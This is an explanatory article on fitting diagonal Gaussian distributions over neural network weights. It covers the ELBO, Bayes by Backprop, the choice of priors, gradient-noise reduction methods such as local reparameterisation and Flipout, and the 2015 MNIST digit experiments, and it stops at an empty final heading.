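# Gaussian distributions over neural network weights: fitting them, predicting with them, and what is known of their calibration and cost

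## Weights as probability distributions, and what that gives

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable constants, called weights. Ordinary training finds one value for each weight so that the function's outputs match a collection of examples. Training a Bayesian neural network instead produces a probability distribution over the values. The network then gives a range of predictions for any input, and the width of that range is a measure of how well the examples determine the answer. The simplest version gives each weight its own Gaussian, a bell curve defined by its mean and variance, and treats all the Gaussians as independent. The idea dates from the early 1990s.

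### The network and its exact posterior

In a feed-forward network, numbers enter on one side, pass through a series of layers and leave on the other, with no loops. Each unit in a layer multiplies every number it receives by a weight, sums the products, adds a further constant called the bias, and passes the result through a fixed nonlinear function. A common choice, the rectified linear unit or ReLU, turns negative sums into zero and leaves positive ones alone. For a network with a single layer of m such "hidden" units between input and output, the lecture slides by Neal (2012), in *Statistical Methods for Machine Learning and Data Mining*, give a formula that amounts to this:

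f(x, w) = v₀ + Σⱼ vⱼ h(uⱼ₀ + Σₖ uⱼₖ xₖ)

Here h is the nonlinear function, the u's are the weights and biases leading into the hidden units, the v's are those leading out, and w stands for all of them together. Researchers usually call all of these "the weights", biases included. In *Weight Uncertainty in Neural Networks*, Blundell, Cornebise and colleagues (2015) trained a network with 2.4 million weights to read handwritten digits. It takes 784 pixel values as input and has two hidden layers of 1,200 units and ten outputs.

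In classification, the softmax function exponentiates the network's raw outputs and divides each exponential by their sum, giving one probability per class. In regression, where the answer is a number, the output is usually treated as the mean of a Gaussian whose variance represents measurement noise. The likelihood is the probability that the network assigns to the answers in the training data, as a function of its weights. Ordinary training looks for the weights that maximise the likelihood, which is equivalent to minimising cross-entropy loss (for softmax) or squared error (for a Gaussian with fixed variance). The result is a point network, with one fixed value per weight.

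The Bayesian treatment adds a prior, a distribution p(w) over the weights chosen before any data come in, and combines it with the likelihood by Bayes' rule:

p(w | D) = p(D | w) p(w) / p(D)

D is the training data, and the left-hand side is the exact posterior. It gives high probability to weights that both fit the data and are plausible under the prior. Blundell and colleagues' paper explains that training a point network with weight decay, the standard penalty on large weights, is the same as searching for the single most probable weights under a Gaussian prior.

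The posterior of a very small model can be worked out by hand. One example is y = wx plus Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.5, with one weight and the prior w ~ N(0, 1²). The posterior is also Gaussian, and its precision (one over the variance) is 1 + Σx²/0.25. Two observations, at x = 1 and x = 2, raise the precision from 1 to 21 and reduce the standard deviation of w from 1 to 0.22. With ten observations at each input, the standard deviation is 0.07.

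This stops working once the model has hidden units. The denominator p(D) is an integral of likelihood times prior over every possible setting of the weights, and it has no closed form when the units are nonlinear. Brute force is infeasible too, since trying just ten values for each weight of the digit network would mean 10 to the power of 2.4 million combinations. The posterior also has a complicated shape, because swapping two hidden units in the same layer, along with their weights, leaves the network's function unchanged. Under the usual priors, every good setting of the weights therefore has an enormous number of equally good copies.

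### One Gaussian per weight

The diagonal Gaussian approximates the exact posterior. Each weight wᵢ gets a mean μᵢ and a variance σᵢ², and the joint distribution q(w) is the product of the separate Gaussians N(μᵢ, σᵢ²). It is called diagonal because its covariance matrix has the variances on the diagonal and zeros everywhere else, and it is also known as the mean-field or fully factorised Gaussian. It doubles the number of values to store, from 2.4 million to 4.8 million for the digit network. A Gaussian that also included the covariance of every pair of weights would need nearly three trillion. Blundell and colleagues' method, Bayes by Backprop, optimises the means and variances with ordinary backpropagation.

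To predict, one averages the network's output distribution over the weights:

p(y | x, D) = ∫ p(y | x, w) p(w | D) dw ≈ ∫ p(y | x, w) q(w) dw

This average is the predictive distribution. It combines the predictions of infinitely many networks, each counted in proportion to its probability. The integral generally has no closed form either, but q is easy to sample from, so a program can approximate the integral by repeatedly drawing a set of weights and running the network, then averaging the results.

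A straight line is a simple example of how Gaussian uncertainty in the weights affects a prediction. Let f(x) = wx + b, with independent w ~ N(1, 0.2²) and b ~ N(0, 0.1²). A sum of independent Gaussians is Gaussian, so f(x) is Gaussian with mean x and variance 0.2²x² + 0.1² = 0.04x² + 0.01. The standard deviation is about 0.22 at x = 1 and about 1.0 at x = 5, because the uncertainty in the slope is multiplied by x.

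With independent Gaussians over the slope and intercept, the variance, here 0.04x² + 0.01, is always smallest at x = 0, whichever two Gaussians are chosen and wherever the training data were. If all the data had been near x = 5, the exact posterior would have correlated the slope and intercept, because a steeper line needs a lower intercept to pass through the same points. Its uncertainty would then have been smallest near x = 5.

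If the same line passes through one ReLU unit and is multiplied by a second weight v ~ N(1, 0.2²), the function becomes f(x) = v · max(0, wx + b). At x = 5 the unit's input is almost always positive, so the output is essentially a product of two independent Gaussians. Its variance is the sum of three terms, 1.01 from the first layer, 1.00 from v and 0.04 from the two acting together, which gives a standard deviation of 1.43. At x = −5 the input is almost always negative, and fewer than one draw in a million gives a nonzero output. At x = 0 half the draws are exactly zero and the other half are spread out above it. The output is not Gaussian even though the weights are, because the ReLU is nonlinear and because multiplying Gaussians across layers does not give a Gaussian. In 1993 Hinton and van Camp, in *Keeping Neural Networks Simple by Minimizing the Description Length of the Weights*, used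 the same three-term sum for networks with one hidden layer and linear outputs. They looked up each hidden unit's mean and variance in a precomputed table, because no simple formula covered its non-Gaussian output.

A network's output is closer to a Gaussian when its layers are wide, because a wide layer adds up many small random contributions and such sums tend towards a Gaussian. *Non-Gaussian processes and neural networks at finite widths* (2019) tested this on one handwritten digit, using a million random draws of all the weights from zero-mean Gaussians in networks with one or two hidden layers. The outputs departed further from a Gaussian as the layers got narrower, and nonlinear units increased the departure. A theoretical correction for finite width matched the simulated outputs down to about 10 hidden units for linear networks and about 30 for ReLU networks. Extra layers also increase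 the departure, according to *The Limitations of Large Width in Neural Networks* (2021). They make the distribution more sharply peaked in the middle and heavier in the tails, so extreme outputs are more common than under a Gaussian of the same variance. Both results concern weights drawn from a prior, before training.

### Two kinds of uncertainty

In the straight-line example, the variance of f(x) measures epistemic uncertainty, which is ignorance about w and b that more data would reduce. Real measurements also contain noise that no amount of data removes, called aleatoric uncertainty. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Valdenegro-Toro, 2026), a set of lecture notes for a course at Groningen, illustrates aleatoric uncertainty with repeated ruler measurements of a table, each of which is still noisy. Its example of epistemic uncertainty is a classifier trained on a hundred dogs and a single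 cat, which would improve with more cat pictures.

In regression, the variance due to uncertainty about the weights and the variance due to noise add. If the noise has standard deviation 0.5, its variance is 0.25 everywhere, and the total variance of a new measurement is 0.05 + 0.25 = 0.30 at x = 1 and 1.01 + 0.25 = 1.26 at x = 5. Most of the variance comes from noise at x = 1 and from uncertainty about the line at x = 5.

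Classification takes more care, because a probability of 0.6 could reflect either kind of uncertainty. Suppose three draws of the weights give the first of two classes probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3. The predictive probability is their average, 0.6. Uncertainty is usually measured by entropy, H(p) = −Σ p ln p summed over the classes, which is zero for a certain prediction and 0.693 nats (the unit for natural logarithms) for an even split between two classes. The entropy of the average prediction, 0.673, is the total uncertainty. The three separate predictions have entropies of 0.325, 0.673 and 0.611. Their mean, 0.536, is the aleatoric part, the uncertainty that remains on average once the weights are known. The difference, 0.137, is the epistemic part. It is the mutual information between the answer and the weights, or how much one would expect to learn about the weights by being told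 the right answer.

The same average can hide very different situations:

| Three sampled probabilities | Average | Total entropy | Mean entropy | Mutual information |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.6, 0.6, 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.673 | 0.673 | 0 |
| 0.9, 0.6, 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.673 | 0.536 | 0.137 |
| 1.0, 0.8, 0.0 | 0.6 | 0.673 | 0.167 | 0.506 |

In the top row, every sampled network gives a probability close to one half, and more training data would probably not help. In the bottom row, the sampled networks give conflicting predictions. An output of 0.6 from a point network would not distinguish the two cases.

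The split between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty is useful, but less definite than the arithmetic makes it look. In their survey *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, Gillis and Trappenberg (2026) stress that it is a modelling convention, since the same variability can count as either kind depending on the model and the input features. For example, variability caused by a missing feature looks like noise until that feature is measured.

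Mutual information also has faults as a measure of ignorance. *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (2026) notes, among other faults, that it is not at its maximum under complete ignorance and that it changes when the predictions shift but their spread stays the same. If the sampled probability is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1, which is one natural way to represent complete ignorance, the mutual information is 0.193 nats. If half the samples give 0 and half give 1, it is 0.693. Shifting the three probabilities from 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 to 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2 lowers it from 0.137 to 0.128, although their spread is unchanged. The paper recommends splitting the variance for each class instead. For 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, the total variance is 0.24, of which 0.18 is aleatoric and 0.06 epistemic, and the epistemic part does not change under the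 shift.

Christensen, Hannemose and colleagues (2026), in *Structural Limits of the Information-Theoretic Uncertainty Decomposition*, point out that estimates of mutual information from only a few weight samples are too low on average. They also found that N samples cannot produce every combination of aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. When the mean entropy is below ln 2/N, which is 0.07 nats for ten samples, each quantity limits the other, and for very confident predictions the aleatoric estimate must be the larger. They proved exactly which combinations are impossible for two classes; for more classes they have a conjecture supported by simulations. In their experiments on small images, with networks of 4 to 41 million weights, the epistemic share of the total fell to about 20% in the largest network, even as accuracy and the detection of unseen classes improved. Their samples came from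 separately trained networks and from dropout, which switches units off at random, but the limit applies to any finite set of predictions, including samples from a diagonal Gaussian. Low mutual information from a large, confident network is therefore weak evidence that the data have narrowed down its weights.

Even so, mutual information remains the usual choice. *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) uses it, citing its record in detecting unfamiliar inputs and likely mistakes, but acknowledges that the two uncertainties often do not separate cleanly.

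### Origins

The Bayesian treatment of networks took shape around 1991 and 1992. *Bayesian Back-Propagation*, by Buntine and Weigend, gave approximate methods for estimating the uncertainty of weights and putting error bars on predictions. *A Practical Bayesian Framework for Backpropagation Networks* (MacKay, 1992) also derived error bars for weights and outputs. It chose between networks using the denominator in Bayes' rule, p(D), called the "evidence", which automatically penalises needlessly flexible networks. A companion paper, *The Evidence Framework Applied to Classification Networks* (MacKay, 1992), argued that a classifier's output should be averaged over the posterior, which moderates the probabilities of the single best network, and reported that this improved performance. These methods approximated the posterior with a Gaussian. *Bayesian Training of Backpropagation Networks by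 the Hybrid Monte Carlo Method* (Neal, 1992) instead simulated a particle moving through weight space, under dynamics that make it visit each region in proportion to its posterior probability. It showed that this could approximate the true predictive distribution as closely as desired, given enough computing. Neal's later book, *Bayesian Learning for Neural Networks* (1996), also examined what a prior over weights implies about the functions a network computes.

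The diagonal Gaussian came from information theory. Hinton and van Camp's 1993 paper considered how to transmit a trained network and its remaining errors in as few bits as possible. A noisy weight takes fewer bits to send, because its exact value hardly matters, but the noise makes the errors bigger. Minimizing the total number of bits gives each weight a mean and a variance. The number of bits needed for the weights is the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the prior to the fitted Gaussian, a measure of how far the data have moved the weights. Their exact calculations needed a single hidden layer and linear outputs, and in *Practical Variational Inference for Neural Networks* (2011), Graves blamed such restrictions for the method's neglect. Graves sampled the weights instead of computing exact integrals, which made the approach workable for most networks. On a speech-recognition test with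 about 140,000 weights, learned Gaussians cut the error rate to 23.8%, from 27.1% for ordinary training. But Graves predicted with only the means at test time, so the Gaussians served to prevent overfitting and gave no error bars. In 2015, Blundell and colleagues removed the bias from Graves's gradients, allowed non-Gaussian priors, and used the weight uncertainty in predictions.

### What users want from it

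People mostly want distributions over weights so that a network can warn them when its prediction may be wrong. Gillis and Trappenberg describe a model that is 95% confident in a wrong class and so goes unquestioned, where a model reporting high uncertainty would have let a person step in. For such warnings to be reliable, about 80% of the cases a network calls 80% likely should turn out true, and its confidence should drop on inputs unlike the training data. Blundell and colleagues gave an early demonstration of the second property on noisy points from a wavy curve. Where there were no points, an ordinary network settled on one extrapolation with a narrow uncertainty band, while the band from the network with Gaussian weights widened. The test used a single curve with one input, so it is weak evidence about images or text.

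Other uses need only a sensible ranking of cases. In active learning, people label the examples with the highest epistemic uncertainty, since those should improve the model most. Uncertainty can also drive exploration in decision problems. Blundell and colleagues had networks choose whether to eat each mushroom in a series. Eating an edible mushroom gave a reward of 5, eating a poisonous one gave −35 or 5 with equal probability, and abstaining gave 0. A network that always took the action with the highest predicted reward ate nothing for about the first thousand mushrooms. One that sampled its weights before each choice tried both options from the start and was soon choosing almost perfectly.

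The variances also show which weights matter. When Blundell and colleagues deleted the 75% of weights whose means were smallest relative to their standard deviations, the digit network's error stayed at 1.24%. Deleting 95% raised it to 1.29%.

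## Fitting the means and variances by gradient descent

No program can compute the exact posterior of a network with hidden units, so we can measure a diagonal Gaussian's distance from it only up to an unknown constant. The constant doesn't depend on the Gaussian's means and variances, so it doesn't affect which ones are best. Fitting them is then ordinary gradient descent with added randomness, and the randomness causes most of the practical difficulty.

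### The evidence lower bound

The Kullback-Leibler divergence of the fitted Gaussian q from the exact posterior is the average, over weights drawn from q, of log q(w) − log p(w | D). Write E_q for that average. Bayes' rule turns log p(w | D) into log p(D | w) + log p(w) − log p(D), and the terms rearrange to

log p(D) = E_q[log p(D | w)] − KL[q ‖ p(w)] + KL[q ‖ p(w | D)]

The first two terms on the right make up the evidence lower bound, or ELBO. The third, q's distance from the exact posterior, is never negative, so the ELBO never exceeds log p(D), the log of the evidence. Since log p(D) does not depend on the means and variances, any change to them that raises the ELBO by one nat brings q one nat closer to the exact posterior.

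The expected log-likelihood, E_q[log p(D | w)], is high when weights drawn from q typically fit the training data. The KL term, KL[q ‖ p(w)], grows as q moves away from the prior. Hinton and van Camp's 1993 bit count had the same two parts.

With a Gaussian prior N(0, s²) on every weight, the KL term needs no sampling. *Practical Bayesian Inference for Speech SNNs* (2026) gives the closed form, which for one weight is

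KL = ½ [(μ² + σ²)/s² − ln(σ²/s²) − 1]

The weights are independent, so the total KL divergence is the sum over all of them. For a weight with fitted distribution N(0.5, 0.1²) and prior N(0, 1), the divergence is ½ (0.25 + 0.01 + 4.61 − 1) = 1.93 nats. Nearly all of this comes from the small standard deviation. The divergence would still be 1.81 nats if the mean were zero, but only 0.125 nats if the mean were 0.5 and the standard deviation 1.

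A penalty of 1.93 nats per weight would total 4.6 million nats for the 2.4 million weights of Blundell and colleagues' digit network. A classifier that guesses evenly among ten digits loses ln 10 = 2.30 nats per image, or about 115,000 nats over 50,000 training images, and a good fit can reduce the loss by only about that much. Most of the weights therefore have to stay close to the prior, which is itself a failure in very wide networks.

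The one-weight model y = wx, with noise of standard deviation 0.5 and prior N(0, 1), is small enough to check the bound by hand. Suppose the two observations are y = 1.25 at x = 1 and y = 2 at x = 2. The exact posterior is then N(1, 0.22²), and log p(D) is −2.60. For q = N(0.5, 0.1²), the expected log-likelihood is −3.68 and the KL term is 1.93, so the ELBO is −5.61. This is 3.01 nats below log p(D), and the gap equals the KL divergence of q from the exact posterior. If q is the exact posterior, the expected log-likelihood is −1.05 and the KL term is 1.55, so the ELBO is −2.60, equal to log p(D). In a real network the ELBO always stays below log p(D), because no diagonal Gaussian matches the posterior.

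KL[q ‖ p(w | D)] is an average over draws from q, so it is large when q puts probability where the exact posterior has almost none, but stays modest when q misses places that the posterior covers. The fitted Gaussian therefore tends to be too narrow. For example, if the exact posterior over a slope and an intercept were Gaussian with a correlation of −0.9, the diagonal Gaussian that minimizes this divergence would give each only 44% of its true standard deviation. Blundell and colleagues acknowledged that variational methods, which fit a simple distribution in this way, underestimate uncertainty. They thought this might make their mushroom-choosing network stop exploring too early, but they did not see that happen.

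### Bayes by Backprop, step by step

The expected log-likelihood has no closed form for a network, so a program has to estimate it from random draws of the weights. These draws are hard to use in gradient descent because a sampled value alone, say w = 0.6, does not determine how it would have changed had μ been slightly larger.

The reparameterisation trick avoids this problem by drawing ε from N(0, 1), which has no adjustable parameters, and computing w = μ + σε. This w has the right distribution and is an ordinary function of μ and σ. With ε held fixed, raising μ by 0.01 raises w by 0.01, and raising σ by 0.01 changes w by 0.01ε. Blundell and colleagues proved that under this substitution the gradient of the average equals the average of the gradients, so the gradient from a single draw is correct on average.

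A standard deviation must be positive, and a gradient step could push it below zero. Blundell and colleagues therefore store a number ρ that can take any value and set σ = log(1 + exp ρ). One step of their method, Bayes by Backprop, goes as follows:

1. Draw a value of ε from N(0, 1) for every weight.
2. Compute w = μ + log(1 + exp ρ)·ε.
3. Run the network with these weights and evaluate f = log q(w) − log p(w) − log p(D | w), a one-draw estimate of the negative ELBO.
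4. Compute the gradient for the mean, Δμ = ∂f/∂w + ∂f/∂μ.
5. Compute the gradient for the width, Δρ = ∂f/∂w · ε/(1 + exp(−ρ)) + ∂f/∂ρ.
6. With learning rate α, replace μ by μ − αΔμ and ρ by ρ − αΔρ.

The factor 1/(1 + exp(−ρ)) is the derivative of σ with respect to ρ. Both gradients contain ∂f/∂w, so one backward pass is enough for both updates. Backpropagation computes the data-dependent part of ∂f/∂w just as it does for a network with a single value for each weight.

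Here is one such step for the one-weight model, starting from μ = 0.5 and σ = 0.1 (so ρ = −2.252), with α = 0.01 and a draw of ε = 1. The weight is 0.5 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.6. The gradient has four ingredients:

- The data give −4 × [1 × (1.25 − 0.6) + 2 × (2 − 1.2)] = −9, where the 4 is one over the noise variance.
- The prior gives w = 0.6.
- The term log q(w) gives −ε/σ = −10 through w.
- The same term gives +10 through μ.

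The first three terms sum to ∂f/∂w = −18.4. Adding the fourth gives Δμ = −8.4, so the mean moves from 0.5 to 0.584, towards the exact posterior mean of 1. For the standard deviation σ, ∂f/∂ρ is zero when ε = 1, and the slope of σ with respect to ρ is 0.095, so Δρ = −18.4 × 0.095 = −1.75. This raises σ from 0.1000 to 0.1017, towards the exact value of 0.218.

A draw of ε = −1 would have given a weight of 0.4, Δμ = −12.6 and Δρ = +0.25, so the step would have shrunk the standard deviation instead of widening it. A single step can therefore go the wrong way, but in this linear model the averages of the two draws, −10.5 for μ and −0.75 for ρ, equal the true gradients. The true gradients are zero at the correct values, μ = 1 and σ² = 1/21.

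The ±10 from log q(w) cancels in Δμ, which leaves the data gradient plus w/s². The KL term therefore acts on the means as weight decay, with its strength set by the prior's variance. Fortunato, Blundell and Vinyals (2017) also make this point in *Bayesian Recurrent Neural Networks*. A program can also use the closed-form KL instead of the sampled log q(w) − log p(w). Blundell and colleagues found neither version better. They used sampling because it also works with priors for which the KL has no closed form, and one of those priors gave their best results.

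### The prior

The simplest prior is a single Gaussian, N(0, s²), for every weight. A common way to set s is to derive it from the weight decay of a point network. *Evaluating Bayesian deep learning for robust biomedical time-series classification under distribution shift* (Sørensen, Richter and colleagues, 2026) does this for two networks that identify sleep stages in recordings from mice and rats, with about 3.5 million training examples. It sets s² = 1/(Nλ), where N is the number of examples and λ is the regularisation strength. The resulting priors have standard deviations of 0.017 and 0.010, compared with 1 for the textbook N(0, 1).

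Blundell and colleagues preferred a mixture of two Gaussians, both centred on zero:

p(w) = π N(0, σ₁²) + (1 − π) N(0, σ₂²), with σ₁ > σ₂

The second component of the scale-mixture prior is very narrow. Blundell et al. tried mixing proportions π of ¼, ½ and ¾, values of 0, 1 and 2 for −log σ₁, and values of 6, 7 and 8 for −log σ₂. With natural logarithms, σ₁ is between 0.14 and 1 and σ₂ is between 0.0003 and 0.0025. Valdenegro-Toro gives a different default pair, 0.1 and 1.5, so "the scale-mixture prior" can refer to very different distributions depending on the implementation.

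The narrow component of the mixture prior lets the network silence weights with only a small KL penalty. With π = ½, σ₁ = 1 and σ₂ = 0.0025, a weight that the network does not need can have the posterior N(0, 0.0025²), which adds almost no noise to the computation and has a KL of 0.69 nats. Under an N(0, 1) prior the same posterior has a KL of 5.5 nats, so the penalty is lower if the weight stays at the prior, where its standard deviation of 1 adds noise to everything downstream. A useful weight at N(0.5, 0.1²) has a KL of 2.63 nats under the mixture, only slightly more than the 1.93 under N(0, 1).

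Graves proposed formulas for updating the prior during training. Blundell and colleagues later tried learning the prior's parameters (s, or π, σ₁ and σ₂) by gradient descent along with everything else, and got worse results. They attribute this to the prior having a handful of parameters while the network has millions, which makes it much easier early in training for gradient descent to change the prior than the weights. The prior soon matches the distribution of the arbitrary starting weights, and the KL term then holds the weights there.

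From the closed-form KL, the prior variance that minimises the total KL term is the average of μ² + σ² over the weights. If the means start with a spread of 0.05 and the standard deviations start at 0.01, that average is 0.0026. Once the prior variance has shrunk to this value, moving one weight's mean to 0.5 adds 48 nats to the KL term, compared with 0.125 under an N(0, 1) prior. One would therefore expect slow convergence and poor local optima. Blundell and colleagues kept the prior fixed and chose its parameters using validation data.

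### Starting values, the weight on the KL term, and the number of draws

The standard deviations usually start small because noise from many weights accumulates in each unit's sum. A unit with 1,000 inputs of size about 1 receives noise of standard deviation 3.2 if every weight has σ = 0.1, and 0.32 if σ = 0.01. At the larger value, the noise can obscure the signal before training begins. For this reason, *Singular Bayesian Neural Networks* (2026), which writes each weight matrix as a product of two smaller ones, recommends starting the standard deviations at 0.1 or 0.01 of the typical size of the means. *Resource-Efficient and Robust Inference of Deep and Bayesian Neural Networks* (2025), a study of small image classifiers, started them at 0.0001.

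Because σ changes slowly, a short run can end with standard deviations that depend mostly on their starting values. When σ is small, its slope with respect to ρ is about σ itself, so each step changes σ by a small percentage. The Adam optimiser moves each parameter by roughly the learning rate per step. At a learning rate of 0.0001, doubling σ from 0.01 to 0.02 means raising ρ by 0.70, which takes around 7,000 steps even if every step increases ρ.

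Sørensen and colleagues tuned only the starting variance specifically for the diagonal Gaussian. They tried four values per network, spanning at least four powers of ten, and chose 0.0001 for both networks, a standard deviation of 0.01. That is close to the widths of their priors, so the precision part of the KL term began near zero. They chose the value by classification score on validation data, which does not measure how good the resulting uncertainty is.

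They initialised the means from a fully trained point network, which skips the early phase when noisy weights have to find a reasonable fit. The rest of their setup is typical of current practice. They computed σ from ρ as in Bayes by Backprop, used Adam with a learning rate of 0.0001, and kept fixed single values for the parameters of normalisation layers, which rescale the numbers passing through the network.

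The ELBO contains one KL term for the whole dataset, so training on minibatches requires dividing that term among them. If an epoch, one pass through the data, has K minibatches, the obvious choice is to give each one 1/K of the KL term, as Graves proposed and as Fortunato and colleagues did for recurrent networks. Blundell and colleagues found that an uneven split worked well, with minibatch i receiving a share of 2^(K−i)/(2^K − 1). With four minibatches the shares are 8/15, 4/15, 2/15 and 1/15. With the 391 minibatches in an epoch of their digit experiment, the first receives half of the KL term and all those after the tenth together receive about 0.1%. The KL term therefore dominates the first few steps of each epoch, and the data dominate the rest.

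Most libraries average the loss over the examples in a minibatch instead of adding it up, so the KL term needs to be divided by the number of training examples, N, as Sørensen and colleagues did. An easy mistake is to divide it by the number of minibatches, which makes the KL term 128 times too strong when each minibatch has 128 examples.

Some practitioners also change the weight on the KL term deliberately. *Resource-Efficient and Robust Inference of Deep and Bayesian Neural Networks* raised it gradually from 0 to 0.25 over 1,000 epochs, which made training less sensitive to the starting values and removed the need to train a point network first. Because the weight stops at 0.25, the final objective is not the ELBO, and the variances are fitted as if each data point had been observed four times.

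Drawing the weights more times per step makes the gradient less noisy but increases the computation proportionally. Blundell and colleagues chose among 1, 2, 5 and 10 draws on validation data. Fortunato and colleagues used one for speed. Sørensen and colleagues also trained with one, but used 10 to monitor validation performance and 30 for final predictions. One draw per step is now the usual choice, and other methods can reduce the noise with less computation than extra draws.

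### Gradient noise and two ways to reduce it

In the one-weight example, Δμ equals −10.5 + 2.1ε, so the draw of ε alone gives it a standard deviation of 2.1. Using more training examples does not reduce this noise if they all share the same ε. A straightforward implementation does share it, running the whole minibatch through one draw of the weights, because a separate draw for each example would need a separate weight matrix for each.

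Kingma, Salimans and Welling (2015), in *Variational Dropout and the Local Reparameterization Trick*, worked out the consequence. For a minibatch of B examples, the variance of the estimated log-likelihood is proportional to

(1/B) Var(Lᵢ) + ((B − 1)/B) Cov(Lᵢ, Lⱼ)

where Lᵢ is the log-likelihood of example i. The first part shrinks as the minibatch grows. The second comes from examples that share weights and so err in the same direction, and it does not shrink. Beyond a moderate size, a larger minibatch buys almost nothing.

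Their remedy, local reparameterisation, uses the fact that the weights affect a layer's output only through the sums that each unit computes. With independent Gaussian weights those sums are Gaussian too, so a program can draw them directly and never draw the weights. For an example with inputs xᵢ to the layer, the sum in unit j has

mean γⱼ = Σᵢ xᵢ μᵢⱼ and variance δⱼ = Σᵢ xᵢ² σᵢⱼ²

and the program draws it as γⱼ + √δⱼ · ζ, with a fresh ζ from N(0, 1) for every unit and every example. With inputs 1 and 2 and weights N(0.5, 0.1²) and N(−0.2, 0.3²), the mean is 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.1 and the variance is 0.01 + 4 × 0.09 = 0.37. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 units, this takes a thousand random numbers per example instead of a million. The covariance in the formula above becomes zero, since no two examples share any noise.

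Kingma and colleagues measured the variance of the gradients in a digit classifier with three hidden layers, using minibatches of 1,000 and weight noise whose standard deviation was proportional to the size of the mean:

| Source of the weight noise | Top layer, after 10 epochs | Top layer, after 100 epochs | Bottom layer, after 10 epochs | Bottom layer, after 100 epochs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
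| One draw for the whole minibatch | 49,000 | 4,300 | 850 | 330 |
| A separate draw for every example | 14,000 | 2,600 | 430 | 250 |
| Local reparameterisation | 7,800 | 1,200 | 190 | 110 |
| No weight noise | 2,800 | 59 | 130 | 9 |

Local reparameterisation gives gradients with about half the variance of those from a separate draw for every example. The gradient for a weight's variance depends on how the noise correlates with the loss, and this correlation is easier to detect with a single ζ per unit than with a thousand ε's, each of which has only a small effect on the loss. Local reparameterisation was also over 200 times faster than separate draws. Late in training, though, the top layer's gradients still had 20 times the variance they would have had without weight noise.

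The calculation is exact only when each weight is used once per example. A convolutional layer applies the same weights at many positions in an image, and a recurrent network applies them at many steps of a sequence, so the sums at different positions or steps share noise and the program cannot draw them independently. *Flipout* (Wen, Vicol and colleagues, 2018) describes a method that also covers these cases.

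Flipout draws one matrix of noise for the whole minibatch and changes its signs differently for each example. Write Ŵ for the shared noise, with entries σᵢⱼεᵢⱼ. Example n gets a random sign sᵢ for each input of the layer and a random sign rⱼ for each output, each +1 or −1 with equal probability, and its noise is

ΔWᵢⱼ = Ŵᵢⱼ · sᵢ · rⱼ

This requires the noise in different weights to be independent and symmetrically distributed around zero, as it is for a diagonal Gaussian. Flipping the sign of a symmetric variable leaves its distribution unchanged, so each example's weights still come from the right distribution and the gradient stays correct on average. In the one-weight model with ε = 1, about half the examples would use w = 0.6 and the others w = 0.4, and their errors would largely cancel.

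Using signs also takes fewer random numbers than drawing separate noise for every weight. In the digit network, 940,800 weights connect the 784 pixels to the 1,200 units of the first hidden layer, but each example needs only 1,984 signs, one for each pixel and hidden unit. The program multiplies the inputs by their signs, multiplies the result by Ŵ, multiplies the outputs by their signs, and adds the product of the original inputs and the mean weights. This takes two matrix multiplications instead of the one needed for shared noise, so a training step takes about twice as long.

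Wen and colleagues also proved how much noise remains. With V the variance of a single example's gradient, the variance for a minibatch of B examples is

- V/B if every example has its own noise,
- V/B + ((B − 1)/B)(C₁ + C₂) with shared noise,
- V/B + ((B − 1)/B) C₂ with Flipout.

C₁ is the covariance between examples due to the signs, and C₂ is the covariance due to the shared magnitudes. C₂ was too small to notice in every network they measured. With shared noise, the variance stopped falling at minibatch sizes between 100 and 1,000, but with Flipout it kept falling in proportion to 1/B up to about 8,000. Local reparameterisation still gave lower variance where it applied.

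Wen and colleagues used Bayes by Backprop with minibatches of 8,192 to train a fully connected and a convolutional digit classifier. On both, Flipout needed about a third as many steps as shared noise. Each Flipout step takes twice as much computation, so the total fell by a factor of about 1.5. On the fully connected network, Flipout did about as well as local reparameterisation. The gain would be smaller with minibatches of 128, because sampling of the data would then account for more of the gradient noise.

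Fortunato and colleagues reduced the noise differently, by shifting the drawn weights along the gradient of the current minibatch. In a network trained to predict the next word in a text, this lowered perplexity after one epoch from 258 to 227. Perplexity is lower when the model gives the true words higher probability. But the method needs an extra gradient at every step, and their implementation ran at 0.4 times the speed of the ordinary network, compared with 0.7 times for plain Bayes by Backprop.

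### The digit experiment of 2015

The experiment that made the method widely known used MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Blundell and colleagues trained on 50,000 images, chose settings on another 10,000 and measured error on 10,000 test images. They compared ordinary training, dropout, and Bayes by Backprop with each kind of prior, in networks with two hidden layers. The test errors were:

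| Units per hidden layer | Weights | Ordinary training | Dropout | Gaussian prior | Mixture prior |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 400 | 500,000 | 1.83% | 1.51% | 1.82% | 1.36% |
| 800 | 1.3 million | 1.84% | 1.33% | 1.99% | 1.34% |
| 1,200 | 2.4 million | 1.88% | 1.36% | 2.04% | 1.32% |

With a single Gaussian prior, the network got worse as it grew, and at 1,200 units its 2.04% error was worse than the 1.88% of ordinary training. With the mixture prior, it improved slightly as it grew and reached 1.32%. Putting distributions on the weights therefore did not help by itself, and whether the network beat ordinary training depended on the prior. A plausible reason is that the mixture lets the network shrink unneeded weights to near zero with little penalty, though the experiment did not isolate this effect.

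The method and dropout performed about equally well. The gap between 1.32% and 1.36% is four images out of 10,000, which a different test set could easily reverse. The gap of 72 images between the priors is much harder to attribute to chance.

The researchers pruned a network with the same 1,200-unit design. Its error before pruning was 1.24% instead of 1.32% because they used the network from the end of training, not the one with the best validation score. They removed the weights with the lowest |μ|/σ first. By this measure, a weight distributed as N(0.5, 0.1²) scores 5 and one still at a zero-centred prior scores close to 0. The scores had two peaks, and about 75% of the weights fell below the dip between them. The error was 1.29% with 95% of the weights removed and 1.39% with 98% removed, which left 48,000. In 2011 Graves had pruned by the same ratio, but removed at most 11% of the weights,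 from a network a twentieth of the size.

Blundell and colleagues reported only error rates for the digits and did not check whether predictions made with 90% confidence were correct 90% of the time. The low error and prunable network show that the fitted Gaussians work as regularisation and that |μ|/σ identifies dispensable weights, but they are not evidence that the predicted probabilities can be trusted.

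### Failing fits, and current software

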